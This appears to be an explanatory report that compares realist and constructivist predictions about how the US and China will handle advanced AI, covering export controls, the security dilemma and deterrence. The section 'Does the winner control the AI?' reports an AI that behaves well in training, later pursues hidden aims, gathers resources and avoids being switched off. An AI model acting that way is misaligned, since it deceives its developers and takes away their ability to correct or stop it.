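# Realist and constructivist predictions for how great powers will handle advanced AI

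## The dispute and the background it needs

Realism and constructivism are two theories of international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another. Realists explain what a state does mainly by its position: how strong it is, how strong its rivals are, and the absence of any government above them all. Constructivists think position settles much less, and that what a state wants depends on how it sees itself and other states and on the standards of conduct it shares with them. The two schools have argued for decades over nuclear weapons and the end of the Cold War. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case, and the dispute over it matters in practice because it bears on whether the United States and China can cooperate on a technology in which they are also the main competitors.

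In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). In November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met again that day in Shenzhen, where they held hands and hugged briefly, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

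A realist can easily explain this. An incident channel weakens neither side and might prevent an accident that would hurt both. Chips are a source of strength, so a government that fears a rival will talk about accidents but keep the chips. A constructivist can easily explain it too. The new licence depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, and the rule puts no such condition on data centres that serve British firms. The constructivist says a Chinese headquarters alarms Washington and a British one does not because Americans see China as an adversary and Britain as a friend. The realist attributes the difference to the fact that China might overtake the United States and Britain could not.

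Officials' statements about their own motives do not settle the dispute. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said it would protect "America's lead in the AI race", which concerns position, and called China "our foremost enemy", which at least partly concerns identity. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators attributed the American wish for AI talks to power, because they thought Washington feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, read China's motives in much the same way, interpreting Xi's language of "strategic stability" at the May summit as a bid for time and room to manoeuvre.

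Realists and constructivists disagree about whether a state's AI policy follows from its position among other states or from how it sees itself and them. Both schools can explain the autumn of 2026 after the fact, so those months alone are not enough to choose between them.

### Anarchy, structure, norm and state identity

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them, not disorder. Someone who sells a used bicycle to a buyer in a distant country is in a similar position, with no practical legal remedy if the money never arrives. Most such sales go well, but the seller would still rather be paid before shipping, and the buyer would rather receive the bicycle before paying. Realists base much of their argument on this reluctance to go first. The incident channel has the same weakness. If one government keeps quiet about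 a serious AI accident, the other can protest or retaliate, but it can't sue. It was also unclear when the White House announced the channel which incidents would justify using it, as Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

In realist theory, structure means anarchy together with the distribution of power among states, and a state's position in that structure shapes its behaviour. Similarly, someone selling onions in a market of fifty stalls has no reason to watch any particular competitor, but the same person running a petrol station would soon start watching the prices at the station across the road. A realist who applies this to AI should expect that if China had the better chips and the United States lacked them, Beijing would write the export rules and Washington would complain about them.

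A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors of a given kind. In most places no law protects a bus queue, yet a person who pushes in usually offers an excuse, which is good evidence that the norm exists. Norms vary with the kind of actor, so a doctor may ask questions that nobody would accept from a fellow passenger. A possible norm for states with powerful AI is that people should stay involved in military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One official's account of a conversation does not establish a norm. There would be better evidence of one if a government kept to the agreement when doing so put it at a disadvantage, or felt obliged to make excuses for a breach.

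State identity is a state's understanding, partly formed by others, of what kind of state it is. Similarly, a new teacher whose pupils treat her as strict may become strict by the end of term. Governments often describe their own countries in public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the chip rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the United States as "the global leader" in the field. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that Xi, in Washington in September, contrasted 250 years of the American Dream with 5,000 years of Chinese civilisation and spoke of two countries with different social systems. The Chinese list of results from that visit also mentions that the two countries fought on the same side in the Second World War.

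A realist would say that most of this has little effect on what states do, and that "global leader" just describes a state's rank accurately. A constructivist would ask whether a state that thinks of itself as the leader behaves differently from an equally strong state that does not.

### Power, interests and ideas

A theory of international relations has a narrower purpose than a history of a single decision. A full history of the chip rule would cover chip smuggling, the president's temper, and the congressional scrutiny that, as Morrison Foerster noted, many people expected. A theorist deliberately leaves out most of this to identify a few causes that explain most of what happens in many cases, and then uses them to predict what should happen in a case nobody has examined yet. The resulting account is less detailed, but its predictions can turn out to be wrong, which is seldom possible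 for a history of one decision.

Scholars usually sort the possible causes into power, interests and ideas, which are conventionally associated with realism, liberalism and constructivism respectively. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) adopted this division for AI in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* because it had already helped explain international institutions in other fields.

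These three approaches are useful because they explain the absence of a treaty in different ways. An explanation based on power may be that the stronger state sees no need for the treaty, or that one side fears the other would gain more. The second is a concern about relative gains, meaning how much a state gains from an agreement compared with its partner. Scholars who start from interests tend to argue that both sides would benefit but neither could check that the other was complying. A third explanation may be that one government regards the proposal as improper, or does not think of the other as the sort of state one makes treaties with.

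Realists and constructivists look at different evidence on AI. Tallberg and colleagues link power to the study of how the largest states compete over where and how AI is regulated, and ideas to the study of how standards spread. They cite research that found different countries' ethical principles for AI converging. That finding is weaker evidence for constructivism than it seems, because the principles were mostly voluntary and a state gives up little by endorsing fairness.

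The same facts can also support more than one family of theories. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton recommends using the security dilemma to understand military AI. This is the realist idea that what one state does to be safer makes another less safe, so both arm. But Burton has also argued that talk of AI as a threat to human existence serves political and commercial purposes, such as raising money for new military projects. The first argument treats fear as a result of the weapons, while the second treats the weapons as partly a result of how people talk about AI.

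Many scholars would rather not choose among the three families of theory. Tallberg and colleagues prefer to treat them as a stock of ideas for explaining particular events, not as rival schools. In *Review* (2023), Arsenault assesses a book on AI and international relations theories and approves of its similar advice to combine approaches. This is sensible for anyone who wants to understand one decision, but a scholar who can cite power in one case and ideas in the next will always have an explanation and will never learn which of the two was responsible.

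### Chips, weights and the balance of power

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that, for at least a decade, the dominant method of building AI has turned ever larger amounts of data and compute into steadily better performance. Other things being equal, a country with more compute can therefore train stronger models and run more copies of them.

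Compute is scarce because very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print their finest features. A government with influence over any of these firms can use it to apply pressure. Control is also easier because chips have to cross borders and the largest data centres are hard to hide. But a company in Shanghai can rent time on a chip in another country over the internet instead of importing one, and the November rule is an attempt to close that route.

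Weights are harder to contain. They are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that training adjusts until a model gives useful answers, and they are stored as a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. These models are called "closed". The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, and cannot take back the copies people have made.

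American companies lead in advanced AI as of December 2026. The strongest publicly available models are closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind these. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the real American lead is probably longer.

Leading in AI models does not by itself make a state more powerful. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. Arsenault similarly criticizes an attempt to calculate an "AI balance of power" from innovation scores, patents and technology exports, because one patent may matter enormously and another not at all. This is awkward for realists, who need the distribution of power as a starting point. If governments can't measure it, they must act on estimates, and a constructivist will say that an estimate shared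 by a whole government is the kind of belief constructivists study. Realists can fairly reply that states have always had to guess at each other's strength, and that guessing wrong has always been dangerous.

Leaders have little doubt that the stakes are high. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote, and Burton recalls Vladimir Putin's remark that the state that leads in AI will be "ruler of the world". The argument is roughly that AI already helps build better AI, and if that help becomes large enough, a small lead could quickly grow into a large one. The leading state might then be able to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so cancel the nuclear deterrent that keeps its rival safe. A state with that advantage, Rendall and colleagues write, could take the world "from anarchy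 to hierarchy". It could enforce agreements on everyone else, which would end the anarchy that realists take as their starting point.

Nearly every step is open to serious doubt. Rendall and colleagues themselves report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. Others expect spies to pass any breakthrough to rival states before it can matter much, or point out that even a brilliant design must still be procured and produced. No state has yet gained this kind of advantage from AI, but the prospect already affects policy. When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed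 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The term "super intelligence" can mislead, because the White House has used it since 2026 to mean AI in general. That is why it appears in the title of a press release about a rule on ordinary data-centre chips. Berkowitz reported that the White House said China had also agreed to the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry's English text of the same agreement uses "AI" throughout.

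### Which states count

A great power is a state with enough military and economic strength that every other state has to take it into account when making plans. The United States and China qualify by any measure, and the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) calls them "the world's two most powerful countries". Russia qualifies because of its nuclear arsenal, although no Russian developer is close to the leaders in AI. The European Union is not a state, and its members keep their own armies, but Tallberg and colleagues rank it with the United States and China among the three main actors in AI, because access to its market is valuable enough that companies elsewhere may adopt its rules, as happened with data protection. Britain, France and India are useful mainly for comparison.

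The United States and China dominate the evidence because they have the leading models and because the United States controls chips that China wants. Their presidents also meet often. The Shenzhen meeting was their third in 2026, and The Straits Times reported that a fourth was likely in December. The evidence is uneven, because American policy can be followed through published rules and disputes in Congress, while much of what outsiders learn about Chinese policy comes from official summaries.

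A deeper problem is that the United States and China are a poor test of the two theories. They are the two strongest states and have opposed political systems, so realists and constructivists will both expect suspicion between them, for different reasons. Cases where power and identity lead to different predictions are more useful, and the chip rule contains some. Besides the restrictions aimed at China, Morrison Foerster lists new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. None of these countries could overtake the United States in AI, and Washington does not regard any of them as an enemy. The stated reason for the requirements is the risk that chips sent there will end up somewhere else.

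## The realist argument: no world government, so power comes first

The realist argument mentions no particular country and no particular weapon. Realists worked it out for armies and navies, and they think it applies to AI as well because it starts from the absence of a world government. Two American political scientists gave the best-known versions: Kenneth Waltz in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and John Mearsheimer in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Mearsheimer's version is easier to check because he lists his premises:

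1. The international system is anarchic, so no authority above states can limit what they do to each other.
2. Every great power has some capacity to attack the others.
3. No state can be certain what another state intends, or what it will intend in ten years' time.
4. Survival is a state's first goal, because a conquered state cannot pursue any other.
5. States are rational in a modest sense. They think about how to survive and how others will react, though often with poor information.

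Mearsheimer concludes that great powers fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain power at each other's expense. He reaches this conclusion without assuming that any state is greedy or warlike. The "tragedy" of his title is that states that only want to be safe still compete. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer 2026) applies the argument to great-power competition since 1800 and to the next fifty years. A summary under the same title in the magazine India's World quotes him as writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

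An essay on the website E-International Relations objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, because Mearsheimer never shows how states that seek only security become aggressive. His answer has to come from the third premise, that states can't be certain of each other's intentions. According to reading notes from MIT Seminar XXI, a course for American officials, all realists consider this uncertainty important. A government may be quite sure that its rival is content today, but it cannot know who will govern the rival when the next generation of weapons is ready, so it prepares for the possibility that those leaders will be hostile.

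Waltz needs fewer premises. He expects states to balance against each other under anarchy whenever they want to survive. He does not assume that they calculate well, because he thinks those that compete badly will copy the successful ones or lose ground. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote his view that "security is the highest end". States also want other things, such as wealth, but they cannot safely put them first.

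In a later article, Waltz described nuclear weapons as perhaps the greatest change of its kind in history, but argued that they changed only how states provide for their security and left anarchy, the absence of a world government, as it was. A follower of Waltz would presumably say the same about AI, unless it let one state rule all the others.

The realist concern with relative gains follows from the same premises. Waltz argued that an insecure state offered a profitable deal must ask "Who will gain more?" Suppose American and Chinese laboratories could exchange a technique that cut the cost of training a model by a tenth in one country and by a third in the other. Two companies with no security worries might well accept, since both would save money. But a government might refuse if it expected its rival to spend the larger saving on weapons. This worry should be weaker when neither side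 can use its gains against the other, as with the incident channel.

### How much power is enough

Offensive and defensive realists both accept that states live in anarchy, cannot read each other's intentions and put survival first. They disagree about what a rational state should do in that position. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book in The National Interest, describes the dispute as being about whether states "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for what is good enough.

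Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, thinks a state's safest course is to become too strong for anyone to challenge, because it can't tell how much power it will need against the rivals it will face in twenty years. He also thinks that attempts to expand succeed fairly often, partly because each state that might resist hopes another will resist instead. He cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39 times.

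Defensive realists, including Waltz, reply that a state seeking too much power frightens others into combining against it. Germany built a large navy before the First World War and later fought Britain, France and Russia at once. Waltz therefore thought states care most about keeping their position. Glenn Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, called offensive realism "a major theoretical advance" but thought it too pessimistic about how states behave.

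Mearsheimer thought that no state could realistically dominate the whole world, because it is too hard to move armies across oceans and land them against resistance. The most a great power could hope for was to dominate its own region. He allowed one exception, a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. Some writers on AI expect superintelligence to provide a very similar advantage. If they are right, an offensive realist has a stronger reason to race for AI than for any earlier technology. Otherwise, a lead in AI is an ordinary advantage, and a state could easily make itself less safe by pursuing it too hard.

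### When one state's safety threatens another

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how states can end up arming against each other even if all of them are satisfied with what they have. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbours. But the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so other states had to worry about it whatever the British intended.

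Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo that follows this reasoning about a proposed railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, each would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memo therefore favoured building, but Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. An argument for racing on AI has the same gap if it compares an American victory with a Chinese one but leaves out mutual restraint.

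Jervis uses two variables to explain why the dilemma is worse at some times than at others. One is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. A state may then have to spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which encourages arms races. It may also do better by striking first than by waiting, which makes crises more dangerous.

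The other variable is whether states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. A fixed fort cannot invade anyone, so a state that relies on forts shows its neighbours that it is probably not planning to attack. Tanks are useful for both purposes and reveal much less. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
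| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | The most dangerous world. Even satisfied states behave like aggressors. | The dilemma remains, but states can all be fairly safe. This fits most of history. |
| **Offensive and defensive measures look different** | States can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may pay. Preparations for it give some warning. | The safest world. Satisfied states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

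Jervis treats nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a world in which defence has the advantage. There is no good defence against nuclear weapons, but a state that attacks will be destroyed in return. Each side therefore needs only enough weapons that it could still retaliate after an attack.

Leaders can also misjudge which world they are in. Jervis argues that Europe before 1914 would have been in the safest world if its governments had understood trenches and machine guns. Instead, they believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, and acted accordingly.

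### The two variables applied to AI

It is unclear whether a dollar spent on AI does more for attack or for defence. James Fearon considers the question in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). AI that finds weaknesses in a rival's computer systems can presumably find them in one's own too, so the net effect in cyber conflict is uncertain if both sides have similar AI. He guesses that AI would favour defence in conventional war, because better surveillance and targeting most endanger whichever side has to cross open ground. He also suggests that if neither side can be sure its systems are free of intruders, both may be less willing to start a complicated operation.

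The incentive to move first is more worrying. A state that has fallen behind and expects the gap to widen might rather sabotage its rival's data centres now than face a much stronger rival later. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a war over this now, because superintelligence is still only theoretical, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But they think leaders might accept much greater risks if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

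AI does much worse on the second variable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that arms control hardly works for AI because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected and often nearly identical. To tell what a state's AI was for, inspectors would need to look into its military and commercial secrets. In the 1970s, Jervis could point to the clearer case of missile submarines, which the two superpowers used mainly for retaliation. Hunting those submarines required different equipment, so a state could show restraint by not buying it. A state can't show restraint this way with a data centre, because the same chips can be used to design drugs or cyberweapons.

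Jervis thought that a state's total spending on arms could still give its neighbours a clue to its intentions. Spending on AI is a weaker clue, since companies build most data centres to make money. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones. This would change one of Jervis's variables, but a state would have to trust that its rival had labelled all its military systems.

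Without such standards, AI belongs in the top row of the table. If defence has the advantage, states can tolerate the resulting suspicion, as they usually have. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm a nuclear power, the world is much closer to the most dangerous case.

### From the same premises to racing and to restraint

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which improve many activities, rather than to a weapon. Its effect on the balance of power would therefore depend on where the useful applications came from. If they came from commercial products, rivals would copy them quickly and an early lead would matter little. If they needed specialised military research, the lead could last longer. Armed forces would also have to reorganise to use the technology.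 Jervis's example of how much this can matter is France, which had tanks in 1940 and might have stopped the German advance if it had used them properly.

Maurizio Tinnirello considers a much larger advantage in *Offensive Realism and the Insecure Structure of the International System* (2019), a chapter that applies Mearsheimer's theory to AI and global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite it among the works arguing that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. An offensive realist who believes this has no obvious reason to settle for parity, because a state with only parity is exposed if its rival makes the next breakthrough.

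*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is probably the most influential realist account of AI. Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They write that where there is "no central authority", states must look after their own strength, and that they compete because of this need rather than a wish to dominate, a view compatible with defensive realism.

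They then argue that AI changes what makes a state strong. Wealth and population used to determine a state's influence, but a state with enough AI agents can turn capital directly into labour, so its number of advanced chips may matter more than its number of workers. They also distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state might become able to subdue rivals without overcoming their nuclear deterrent, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel the deterrent as well and leave other states at its mercy.

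Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that expects a rival to gain a strategic monopoly may attack the rival's data centres first. They recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They use this reasoning to support a policy of deterring rivals by threatening sabotage. The states in their account are no more aggressive by nature than Waltz's, but they behave more aggressively because they believe that whoever gets superintelligence first can win everything.

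Rendall and colleagues also start from the security dilemma, but argue for restraint. An American race for superintelligence could push China into racing even if it is not doing so now. At most one could win, and it might not be the United States. Both would be more afraid of being overtaken and have less time to make their AI safe. Rendall and colleagues therefore want Washington to work on safety, with China if possible and alone if necessary, and to share what it learns. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side gained from an accident on the other side.

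Sharing safety technology is a good answer to worries about relative gains, but it works in fewer cases than it seems to. A lock on a warhead does little except make it safer, but a method that makes an AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army. A government might therefore want to keep some of the best safety research to itself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that safety was a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead would have time to slow down and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this would work only if China refrained from attacking while it fell behind and then accepted American terms. The United States would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

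### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Much of the disagreement among realists depends on whether a lead in AI would be enough to overcome a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence would be enough, and gives his reasons in Kreps and colleagues.

Fearon's argument starts with nuclear deterrence. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. He argues that faster economic growth or better drones do not change this.

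To escape the auction, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work without a full test beforehand. The defender could respond with decoys or move its submarines into large inland lakes. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country, as criminals smuggle drugs. Better intelligence doesn't remove these problems, because some of the necessary information doesn't exist in usable form. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between plans, no AI elsewhere can predict the result before the order goes out.

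Someone can always reply that a superintelligence would find a way. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but he thinks discussion of policy becomes pointless if writers may assume any power they like. This is reasonable, although it shows only that nobody can plan for such an AI, not that it is impossible.

His conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. He allows that AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and he mentions that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also grants that AI might weaken existing nuclear forces enough to prompt an expensive and dangerous effort to restore them. Most importantly, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do, so a state could attack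 to prevent an advantage that its rival was never going to have. The European governments of 1914 made this kind of error.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions the value of a lead in a different way. He argues that in past industrial revolutions the advantage went to the country that spread general-purpose technologies most widely through its economy, rather than, as many assume, to the one that invented a major technology or dominated the newest industry. Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and mass production methods, and it had many more engineers who could use them. Japan later led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry without overtaking the United States. On this view, a country could have the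 best AI models and still lose ground to one whose factories, hospitals and small firms made better use of slightly weaker ones.

Fearon's and Ding's arguments are independent. Fearon could be right that no lead in AI defeats a nuclear deterrent, even if invention matters more than Ding thinks. Ding could be right about economic growth even if a sudden military breakthrough were possible. They agree that turning an idea into something useful takes time. Fearon adds that the main military benefit of AI may go to the state that uses it to transform its arms industry, which would depend on political and organisational skill as much as on the AI.

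*National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, similarly warns against assuming that whoever uses the most AI soonest will win, partly because adopting AI can cause accidents and create new weaknesses. A state can also want its own AI without expecting to dominate the world. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expects independent, cutting-edge AI to be essential to being a great power, for economic as well as military reasons.

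The weak point in Ding's case is that his historical examples all depended on people learning new skills, which took decades. If AI agents can do the work of adopting AI, the delay may be much shorter. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this when they write about turning capital into labour, and Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering. But an agent that can rewrite a factory's software still cannot rebuild the factory by itself, or persuade a ministry to change how it buys weapons. Ding's argument is therefore most convincing for production and the armed forces, and least convincing for work that people do entirely on computers, including AI research.

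### Does the winner control the AI?

Private companies own the leading American models and have their own aims, but realists usually treat a country's AI as something its government has, like a navy. A realist can reply that private ownership matters less as the stakes rise. A government that thinks its survival is in danger can restrict what a company sells or take over the company, and the US government already decides which foreign customers may buy advanced chips. That reply holds only if officials notice a dangerous development in time to act on it.

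The objection that nobody may be able to control a superintelligence is harder to answer. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers train an AI by rewarding what it does, so they know little about why it does it. An AI could behave well throughout training and then pursue some other aim once people relied on it. If it were also far more capable than people, it might end up ruling the state that won the race to build it. This could happen even if the AI were not hostile, because whatever its aim, it would probably do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. Rendall and colleagues note that this closely resembles the realist explanation of why states seek power.

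A realist can use the resemblance to defend the theory. If an uncontrolled AI could end a state's existence, a state that puts survival first must guard against it. Rival states have combined against a greater danger before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Germany. Both could see that danger, but experts disagree about whether anyone would recognise a dangerous AI before it was too powerful to stop. Governments may also knowingly take the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials could accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

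On realist premises, whether a state should race depends on how much it fears its rival compared with the AI, and on what it expects the rival to do. A government that fears its rival much more than it fears the AI will probably race. One that fears the AI more has a reason to stop, but only if it expects the rival to stop as well. If the rival carries on, the government that stopped still faces the danger of an uncontrolled AI and has also given up its chance of being first.

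## The constructivist argument: interests depend on identities and norms

Alexander Wendt, probably the most influential constructivist, accepts all five of Mearsheimer's premises but rejects his conclusion. In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), a reply to Mearsheimer, he argues that these premises show only that war is possible. States can't be certain that others won't attack, but Wendt notes that he can't be certain of walking safely to class either. The likelihood of an attack depends on what the states think of each other, which Mearsheimer's premises leave out.

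Wendt's argument in *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992) begins with the claim that people act towards things according to what those things mean to them. Canada and Cuba are both close to the United States and much weaker than it, but American military power means something very different to each of them. The distribution of power is similar in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

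He then argues that interests depend on identities. For example, someone may have an interest in publishing research because she is a professor. States can have several identities at once, such as "sovereign" and "leader of the free world". A government that thinks of its country as leader of the free world may take an interest in a distant war that an equally strong country would ignore.

Identities, in turn, come from interaction. If one state arms, its neighbour may feel threatened and arm too, and after some years each will regard the other as an enemy. If a state reassures its neighbours instead, as Wendt thinks the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s, they may gradually stop seeing it as an enemy. Two states that had never met would have no reason to be either enemies or friends. Wendt therefore regards self-help, in which each state relies on itself for security, as a practice that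 states have created by how they treat each other and that anarchy permits but does not require.

A realist can object that a single aggressive state can force all the others into self-help. Wendt accepts that such states are dangerous, but thinks the result depends on whether the other states trust each other. An aggressor does well if they don't, but is more likely to face a coalition if they do, as Iraq did in the Gulf War of 1991.

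### Enemies, rivals and friends

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt describes three forms anarchy can take, depending on how states see each other. He did not discuss AI, so the last column of the table is this report's application of his categories to it.

| How states see each other | What each expects of the other | What this might mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Enemies** | The other does not accept our right to exist, and only weakness will limit its violence. | Any lead by the other is a threat to survival, and sabotage may seem justified. |
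| **Rivals** | The other accepts our right to exist, but may use force to get its way in a dispute. | Both compete for military and commercial advantage, but can agree to avoid shared disasters. |
| **Friends** | The other will not use force against us, and will help if someone else attacks. | Each can sell the other chips and may welcome its progress. |

By these definitions, the United States and China are rivals. Each recognises the other as a sovereign state, and their presidents visit each other. Wendt would probably consider Moolenaar's phrase "our foremost enemy" too strong. But the relationship could get worse if each government came to believe the other would use superintelligence to rule it.

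Wendt agrees with realists that enemies assume the worst, watch each other's military strength closely and may strike first if war seems near. As in Jervis's security dilemma, even a satisfied government may act like an aggressor, which its rival will then take as proof of hostility. Wendt disagrees with realists about the cause. He argues that Waltz's question of who will gain more from a deal is urgent for enemies but much less so for friends, even though friends also live in anarchy.

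Wendt says states often find it hard to change their shared beliefs, even though they created them. The more deeply they have absorbed a belief, the harder it is to change, and this applies to hostility as much as to friendship. If ideas mattered as little as realists think, states could drop them easily, but an American official who grew up thinking of China as a rival will not stop because of one good summit. Constructivism is therefore less optimistic than people sometimes assume.

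### British warheads and French models

In his best-known example, Wendt wrote that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Americans see Britain as a friend and do not see North Korea as one. If capability alone determined how much one state feared another, the United States would fear the British weapons more.

A similar comparison for AI needs a strong model from a friendly country. Suppose Mistral, the leading French developer, and a Chinese company released models equally good at finding weaknesses in software. American officials would very likely ask whether the Chinese army was using the Chinese model and whether that model contained hidden flaws. They would probably see the French model, or a British one, mainly as competition for American companies.

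Realists have a better answer here than they have to the nuclear example. In Wendt's comparison, Britain has more warheads than North Korea, but China is much stronger than France in almost every way that matters for AI, with more engineers, more electricity and a far larger army. A model is more useful to a country that can run more copies of it and connect them to more factories and weapons, so the same model could be more dangerous in China than in France. A realist would therefore expect the United States to be more alarmed by the Chinese model even if identity made no difference.

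The comparison works better with Iran in place of China. Iran is weaker than France and has no nuclear weapons, but an Iranian model of the same quality would surely alarm Washington more than Mistral's. Capability can't explain the difference, so a realist has to say that France is an ally of the United States and Iran is not, or that Iran's intentions seem worse. Stephen Walt, himself a realist, argued that states balance against threats, which depend partly on apparent intentions, rather than against power as such. Wendt replies that this explanation relies on a social fact, though the theory was supposed to be about material power.

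Realists could still win the argument by showing that alliances follow from power. This is plausible for the origins of NATO, because the United States and Western Europe had good reason to combine against the Soviet Union whatever they thought of each other. It is less plausible after 1991, because NATO outlasted the Soviet Union even though Waltz expected the alliance to fade.

But capability still matters between friends. In the mid-1960s the US government refused to license exports of the most powerful American computers for France's nuclear weapons programme, although France was an ally. Few Americans feared a French attack, but the government did not want another independent nuclear force, even a friendly one. Identity seems to affect what a government fears from another country's technology, but if the technology is important enough, the government will worry even when a friendly country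 has it.

Wendt allows that material facts sometimes decide the outcome by themselves, as in a hotel fire, where people's ideas about each other presumably matter little to who runs for the exit. Superintelligence might be such a case if it could disarm the United States, which would then be unable to retaliate and would depend entirely on the other state's goodwill. Even a British breakthrough might then frighten Washington. Destructive power alone would not be enough, since Americans do not fear British warheads, which could do terrible damage but would leave the United States able to retaliate. If Fearon is right that superintelligence could not disarm the United States, Wendt's argument applies to AI much as it does to nuclear weapons.

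### How norms spread

Wendt's work is mostly about how pairs of states see each other. Other constructivists study norms, which can influence many states at once. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink use evidence from women's suffrage and the laws of war to describe how a norm develops in three stages.

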